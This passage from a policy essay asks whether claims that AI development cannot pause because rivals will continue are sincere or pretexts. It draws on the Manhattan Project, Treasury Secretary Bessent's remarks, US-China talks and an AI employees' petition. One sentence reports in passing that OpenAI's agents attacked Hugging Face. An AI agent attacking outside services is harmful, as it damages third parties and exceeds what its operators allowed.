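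Rotblat was sincere, but he had been wrong about the danger since 1942, when the German army stopped treating the bomb as a wartime project. He later doubted that the threat of retaliation would have deterred Hitler anyway. His departure still shows that the German threat had been his real reason for working on the bomb. Leaving was also hard on him, because security officers accused him of spying and he could not tell his colleagues his reasons.

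Most of the other scientists stayed. Rotblat recalled that many wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan. The second reason was a new argument that did not depend on the danger of a German bomb, though it was not necessarily a pretext.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had a different reason. He testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge in 1942, he had regarded the Soviet Union as the enemy and run the project on that basis. Some members of a large project can therefore sincerely believe in one threat while its leaders are thinking of another. If the members of a joint AI project were told that they could not pause because of a particular rival, they would want to know whether its leaders would pause if that rival stopped.

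### Bessent on China

On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the national version of the argument: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). This is a reasonable argument against a long American pause without a Chinese one, since Chinese companies are only months behind.

China's response also gave his prediction some support. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry responded to American calls for a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering". But Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think this position reflects the rivalry with the United States and may change when Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

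Bessent's reasoning implies that the United States could pause if China did, though he left open whether it would. That reasoning is not an argument against proposing a joint pause. It would not apply to a joint project that included China unless there were separate evidence that China would leave.

He does give estimates, but they seem to make no difference to his conclusion. In April he put the American lead at three to six months, according to Curtis in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. By late May he was describing China as "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk of AI and said that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead, "so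 we have to stay ahead". On this reasoning, nothing about China's progress could ever favor a pause, because a small lead leaves the United States no time for one and a large lead is leverage that it must not give up.

Governments have some reason to value leverage. The United States got good terms in Intelsat because the Europeans could not manage alone. But leverage is useful only if a government eventually trades it for something, and a pause with inspections would be an obvious thing to ask for.

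Bessent has a better record on denial measures. In November he welcomed new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under license, although it had ordered few. Bessent added that China's own chipmaking effort was probably many years behind. If he is right, a short American pause would be less risky than he suggests, though better algorithms and rented chips can make up for some of the hardware China lacks.

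Bessent also said in September that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes his warning that there would be "no day after tomorrow". He gives this fear of domination so much weight that he could reject almost any pause. Someone who shares his estimate of Chinese progress but worries more about loss of control could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

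### The talks between Trump and Xi

The two governments were willing to cooperate on smaller matters. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs.

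*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He saw no conflict between this and competition, which suggests that he accepts limits when both sides do. However, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

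The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), so it isn't evidence of whether China would refuse a mutual pause. In September Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping its development under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. They took similar positions in Shenzhen. Xi's phrase doesn't constrain China until it comes with a limit that inspectors can check. Trump's opposition to new rules makes it less likely that anyone will propose such a limit.

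Each side also takes the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent thinks China joined the talks because it was behind. Chinese commentators say the United States wanted them because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). Given these beliefs, either side could easily see the other's offer to slow down as a reason to speed up.

### The employees' statement

"Pacing the Frontier", a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, came out on July 28, and the number of signatories later rose to nearly 1,400. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces the full text and notes that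 both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

Like Bessent, the employees start from the fact that rivals will not stop on their own, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that this is a reason to make a joint slowdown possible. Their request does very well on the second test, because inspections and ways to check compliance would make a pause safer.

They did not say when they would use those tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. A signature is therefore weak evidence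 that somebody would support a pause at a particular threshold. Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks the danger is much greater, criticized the cautious wording, such as the claim that society "may need" to buy time. thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and had attracted more signatures.

The companies' actions are better evidence. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company that says it can't slow down without outside verification should want such audits, unless it has a specific objection to how a bill would run them. On the other hand, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, presumably at some loss to itself.

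OpenAI also set a condition long ago for giving up the race. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), it promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first, and to help that project. A well-run joint project might qualify, but OpenAI would decide whether it did, and a company in a race can easily find fault with a rival.

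### Containment, gifts and incumbents

Chinese commentators see little difference between the two American camps. The experts Qi interviewed for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argue that Bessent and Amodei both want to stay ahead, Bessent by continuing and Amodei by slowing everyone down. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going.

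Those who suspect a pretext have some evidence. Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with calls for tighter chip controls on China and action against the copying of American models. To Beijing, that looks like a plan to preserve the American lead. Anthropic later delayed pretraining by six weeks, which is a small counterexample to Ma's prediction. Neither point affects whether the AI is dangerous, and a slowdown that suits the United States could still protect China from a catastrophe.

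The Chinese criticism exposes a problem with the test about denial measures. Support for chip controls suggests to an American that somebody takes the danger of a breakaway program seriously, but it suggests to a Chinese official that the danger is an excuse for containment. A joint project could reduce this suspicion by making its denial measures apply equally to every member and take effect only when one leaves.

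The foreign ministry would not do well on the tests either. It called for open development "for good and for all", but Qi reports no level of danger at which China would stop. A government can accuse others of using a pretext while having its own interest in continuing.

In the United States, some critics object that a slowdown would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that Amodei's plan would stifle American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, while developing countries adopt Chinese ones. By his figures, users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen model three billion times in six months. Losing those countries to Chinese models would be a serious commercial and diplomatic setback. But Leavy's argument doesn't show that the Chinese program would be less safe, so it supports only the fear of domination.

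Others think the slowdown would protect the companies already in front. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies use rules to hold back newer ones. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sacks also told the companies to slow down on their own if their models frightened them and to stop pretending they needed permission. He suspected they wanted protection from lawsuits.

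This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's argument. If a country cannot pause because its rivals will continue, a company has the same excuse. Sacks could answer that it doesn't matter which American company leads as long as one of them stays ahead of China. That answer is consistent with a fear of Chinese domination, but not with a fear that the least careful developer will set the pace.

The suspicion about incumbents is easier to check than anyone's motives. A limit on how fast the most capable models improve would mostly restrain the leaders, while expensive paperwork for every developer would mostly burden small companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson, whom Qi also cites, rejected a moratorium because of China but said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Self-regulation leaves no way to tell whether anyone is being careful, so his position does badly on the second test even if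 he is right about China.

### How belief in a race can start one

In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages each side to see the other as a threat and makes cooperation look naive. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of an all-out Chinese effort to reach superintelligence first, and that the American story of such a race could help create one. China's planned $295 billion data center network makes his claim about Chinese efforts harder to defend now. But China may have planned the network partly because of American chip controls, which would support his claim that the story could help create a race.

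In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a speech about an unstoppable rival can lead firms to race when they would otherwise have held back, but only at intermediate risk, where each firm does what it expects the other to do. Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause could be such a speech, since Chinese officials hear it too.

A large lead could provoke aggression from a rival, which would be worse than faster development. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) cites a warning by FP Analytics that if China thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. He also notes that Amodei is inconsistent, because he fears that advanced AI will escape human control but assumes, when he discusses China, that it will be a weapon that stays under human control. It can be reasonable to fear both outcomes, but they cannot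 both be very likely.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also raises the risk of nuclear conflict and leaves less time for safety research to work. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers and think cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. It is hard to test whether they are right about domination, and a government may race simply because it believes that the winner takes everything.

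Some rivals would race no matter what anyone said. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint in 1950 for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on with its own bomb either way. Softer language achieves nothing against a government like that, so the other countries have to rely on denial measures, their own lead or the ability to catch up.

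However, the fact that one member of a joint project would race regardless is a poor argument against a pause, because that member would probably leave even if the project continued. Its departure could be more dangerous if the others had stopped, but that is a reason not to pause only if an early restart and denial measures would fail.
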